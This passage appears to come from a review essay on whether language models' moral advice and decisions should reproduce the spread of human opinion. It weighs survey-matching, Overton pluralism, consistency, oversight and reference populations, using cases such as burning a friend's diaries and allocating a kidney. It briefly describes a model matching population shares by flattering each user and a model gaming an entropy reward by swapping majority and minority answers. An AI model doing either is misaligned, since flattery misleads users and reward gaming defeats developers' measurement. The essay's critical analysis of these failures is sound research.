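The strongest reason to want varied advice is that many people may ask the same model. Suppose a million people face the diaries scenario, 55% would burn the diaries if left alone, and a random 20% do whatever the model recommends. If the model always recommends burning, the share who burn them rises to 64%. If it recommends burning to 55% of the people who follow its advice, the share stays at 55%. Some such influence is realistic, since Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated answers from language models affected users' judgments.

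The problem would also arise often. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examines GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with separate answer distributions for each country. In 56.8% of the question–country pairs, no option got more than 60% of the answers. The figure could be lower for everyday requests, because surveys tend to ask about subjects on which people differ and many survey questions have more than two options.

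Comparing a model with people can also expose unwarranted certainty in the model, which accuracy calibration can't do when there is no agreed correct answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney and differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Among people, 17.31% of answers were the minority choice. For eight models, each run 60 times, the figure was between 0.24% and 6.19%. Dickerson and colleagues argue that when a model keeps returning one option, it makes that option look authoritative and hides reasonable disagreement, so the people affected have less chance to contest the choice.

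However, matching would not show an individual user that a question is contested, because each user normally sees one answer. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that a model could even match a population by flattering everyone in it. If 55 users hint that they want to burn the diaries and 45 hint that they want to hand them over, a model that agrees with each of them splits its advice 55/45. Its TVD from people and its entropy gap are then both 0, although no user has heard an opposing argument.

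Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore look for pluralism within a single conversation. They want a model to admit the limits of the view it gives, point out conflicts with other reasonable views, and change its position only for a reason, not because the user insists. None of this requires it to give different verdicts to different people.

### An adviser that picks at random

An adviser that matches public opinion will often contradict itself. If someone asks it about the expenses twice, in separate conversations, the probability of two different recommendations is 2 × 0.70 × 0.30, or 42%. For the diaries, it is 49.5%. People expect a friend's advice to depend on reasons, and would probably lose trust in a friend whose advice changed overnight for no reason.

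Random advice also serves individuals worse than its effect on the overall shares suggests. If the recommendation doesn't depend on the user's own view, a matching model will disagree with the user 49.5% of the time on the diaries and 42% on the expenses, compared with 45% and 30% for a model that always recommends the majority answer. Matching preserves the overall shares by pushing some people each way, but it doesn't help each person act on their own values. Giving that help is closer to the steerable aim.

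Some human answers also make bad advice. A model that matched human answers to the wallet scenario would tell 50,000 of a million users to keep the cash. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and suggest first limiting the options to reasonable ones. If that removes "keep the cash", the model always recommends returning the wallet. Its entropy gap is then −0.286, so removing the bad advice worsens the score for its own choices.

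More varied verdicts might also make advice depend more on wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small changes to the text rarely reversed a model's verdict when it was already decided, and that reversals were more common when it was less certain at the start. Increasing the entropy of a model's choices would not necessarily cause more reversals, but a developer who did so should check for them.

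### Choosing consistently and reporting the division

A model can avoid most of these problems by giving the same recommendation each time and describing the disagreement accurately. For example, every user might get the answer, "I would burn them, because she asked you to, but about 45% of people would hand them over." A benchmark that scores only choices would rate this model as badly overconfident, even though every user learns how divided people are.

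The reply doesn't fully answer the worry about influence. In the example of a million people, the 20% who follow the recommendation may ignore the percentages, and the total would still move to 64%. A model could avoid this by only explaining both sides, but some users want a recommendation, and in the wallet case they should get one. If the model first asked users what matters to them, its advice could vary for a reason. That would also make flattery easier, so the model should still mention the best argument against the option the user prefers.

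Presenting several views can make a fringe view look as well supported as the main one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they add that models struggle to do this. Doing so requires an accurate forecast of human answers, so human entropy is useful for testing advice even if it is the wrong target for the recommendation.

Developers can also train a model to include several views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a single small model, and cites earlier work that urged developers to move from distributional to Overton pluralism. Overton pluralism seems the better aim for advice when several answers are reasonable.

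### Taking an action

A model that acts on its own can't leave the decision to the user. If it chose each kidney patient as often as people did, it would pick the patient fewer people favoured in about 17 of every 100 decisions, averaged across the study's 14 choices. Two identically described pairs of patients could get opposite results. The losing patients could fairly ask why, and the only explanation would be chance. Dickerson and colleagues studied how models judge moral trade-offs and did not propose their scenarios as a hospital policy.

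Lotteries are arguably justified when two people have equally good claims. But a fair lottery would normally give equal claims equal odds and announce those odds in advance. Odds copied from a survey measure how popular each choice is. If 30% of respondents would give a kidney to a particular patient, that percentage does not establish how strong the patient's claim is.

Randomness can also make a system harder to oversee. Sorensen and colleagues say it is undesirable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled, as in customer support. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar add that people can cooperate with an agent more easily if they can predict how it will respond to moral reasons.

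Their objection to copying collective judgments goes further, because a group's yes-or-no judgments can contradict one another, much as majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose everyone agrees that they should burn the diaries only if the dead friend's request is binding and nobody else has a claim to the diaries. Three equally large groups answer as follows:

| Group | Is the request binding? | Does nobody else have a claim? | Decision |
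|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | burn |
| Second | yes | no | hand over |
| Third | no | yes | hand over |

Two thirds of people accept each condition, but two thirds also refuse to burn the diaries. A model that adopted the majority answer to each question would therefore contradict itself. A model that matched the human shares on each question independently would contradict itself in 13 of 27 cases (48%). Matching how often people give each full set of answers would avoid the contradiction, but few surveys collect full sets, and the model would still reach different decisions in identical cases.

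Snoswell and colleagues propose a different standard for both advisers and agents. A model should reach verdicts within a reasonable range, justify them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes. Of the 69 studies of moral competence they surveyed, 52 compared models with a reference answer, 28 tested consistency, and 10 tested whether verdicts were reasonable. The standard doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable, and in contested scenarios people often disagree about that too. Human answers can show that a view has real support, but support alone doesn't make it reasonable.

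It is still dangerous for many decision-makers to rely on the same model. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of rejecting an applicant, independently. The chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use the same consistent model, she gets either ten rejections or none. Sorensen and colleagues cite this kind of shared decision-making as a source of unfairness. Using different models or criteria would reduce the risk without requiring any one model to decide at random.

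### Disagreement and moral uncertainty

How uncertain a model should be is a separate question from how much the public disagrees. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) explains that philosophers use "moral uncertainty" for one agent's uncertainty about which moral view is correct, while public disagreement is a difference between people. If 100 people are each 55% sure that burning the diaries is right, and each acts on the likelier view, all 100 burn them, and the entropy of their answers is 0 despite their uncertainty. If 55 people are certain that burning is right and 45 are certain that it is wrong, the entropy is 0.993.

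Nor is the share of people who choose an answer the probability that it is right. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that exactly one of the two options is right, that neither is likelier in advance, and that each person independently finds the right one with probability $c$. After 55 votes to 45, the odds in favour of the majority are

$$\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{55-45} .$$

The majority has a 98% chance of being right at $c = 0.6$ and a 60% chance at $c = 0.51$. If $c$ is below one half, the minority is more likely to be right. If people had the same upbringing or copied one another, their votes contain much less information than the formula assumes. We can't tell from a response distribution which of these cases applies.

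People can also agree and be wrong. Large majorities have accepted practices, such as slavery, that few people now defend. A model that matched those majorities' answers would have had low entropy and a total variation distance near zero, but this would not have been evidence that it was right.

Other splits come from missing facts. Suppose the 30 people who report the colleague don't know that the company allows one private dinner a month on expenses. Once they learn this, they all choose to say nothing, and the entropy falls from 0.881 to 0. A model that knows the rule should be sure of its own answer from the start, but it should still forecast a 70/30 split for people who haven't heard of the rule. The two-version test described earlier for unclear wording can also detect this kind of split.

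Disagreement can still be a reason for doubt. Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask how far someone should revise a judgment on learning that others, perhaps equally well informed, reject it. If informed people split evenly on a scenario and a model is 99% certain of one answer, evaluators have reason to ask what supports that answer. A good argument might justify the certainty. Evaluators can use the entropy of human answers to find scenarios that need this check, but not to determine how confident the model should be.

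### Whose answers count

Even a forecaster needs to know which population to forecast, and choosing one for general advice is partly a moral decision. Suppose 90% of people in one country burn the diaries, and 20% do in another country with four times the population.

| Reference population | Share who burn | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller country | 90% | 0.469 |
| Larger country | 20% | 0.722 |
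| Both, with equal weight for each country | 55% | 0.993 |
| Both, with equal weight for each person | 34% | 0.925 |

A model whose choices have an entropy of 0.8 bits has higher entropy than the answers from either country, but lower entropy than the answers from both combined. Better sampling would make the estimate in each row more precise, but it can't determine which row the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues ask the same question about general chatbots, which have no obvious target population.

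A model's users are only one candidate for the group whose disagreement it should reproduce. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that people who never use a system can still be affected by it, such as patients whose doctors use a model to help take notes. In the diaries scenario, the daughter has more at stake than most potential respondents, but a general survey would give people in her position very little weight.

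*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes the opinions surveys record, so copying them may also copy existing exclusions, and that opinions change over time. A distribution can therefore look neutral even though somebody chose the people, the date and the weights. Any score should be reported with the reasons for those choices.

A model can predict a whole population's answers well and still make large errors about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose the same option, and a model reverses the two percentages. It still predicts 50/50 overall, for a TVD of 0, but scoring each group separately gives a TVD of 0.60. If the model used those forecasts to advise people by group, it would misjudge most of them.

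Wu and Bodhwani recommend separating the description of people's views from the decision about how to use them. A pollster needs the true share of people who hold each view. A tool for public debate might give a neglected argument more space, and a policy designed for fairness might prioritize the group it serves worst. The last two would depart from human frequencies on purpose, so a poor match with them would not by itself be a failure.

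### Training on the score

A score can be useful for measuring a model but harmful as a training target. If a developer rewards a model for matching the entropy of human answers in its own choices, the model can earn the reward by swapping the majority and minority answers, as the earlier examples showed. Rewarding a match to the full distribution removes that loophole, but it would still train the model to recommend keeping the wallet's cash 5% of the time. It is safer to train the model's forecasts of human answers, using log loss or the Brier score, and to judge its recommendations by a separate standard.

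Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the instruction-tuned, one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to match the share of people who chose each answer to political opinion questions. Jo used 70% of the 1,506 questions for training and the rest for validation and testing. Jo trained with log loss on the human shares and measured the result with Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart two answers are on a scale. The mean distance on new questions fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards.

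Using a single temperature for every question reduced the distance to 0.17 without further training, so about half the improvement could be achieved by changing only the model's overall certainty. The remainder suggests that training taught the model something about individual questions, though Jo did not report entropy correlation for this test. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave a distance of 0.11, but this requires human answers to every question, including the new ones.

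What the model learned carried over only between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said, and the model lost some of its ability to write creatively. This was one very small model, and others may react differently, but a developer who trains a model on the shares of people who chose each answer should also test abilities that seem unrelated.

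Dickerson and colleagues found that, for the kidney choices, training on a small number of human decisions brought models closer to people's choices and made them express indecision more often, but did not fully reproduce the human pattern. How often a model picks "toss a coin" is also a different measure from how much its choices vary. A model that always picks "toss a coin" has an entropy of 0, even though it reports indecision every time.

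Once developers train a model on a set of scenarios, a high score may show only that the model has learned the answers to those scenarios. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of their 69 studies used fixed cases, and they warn that newer models may have been trained on the widely available ones. A benchmark that developers use as a target therefore needs a regular supply of unpublished scenarios with new human answers, including some on topics the training data did not cover.
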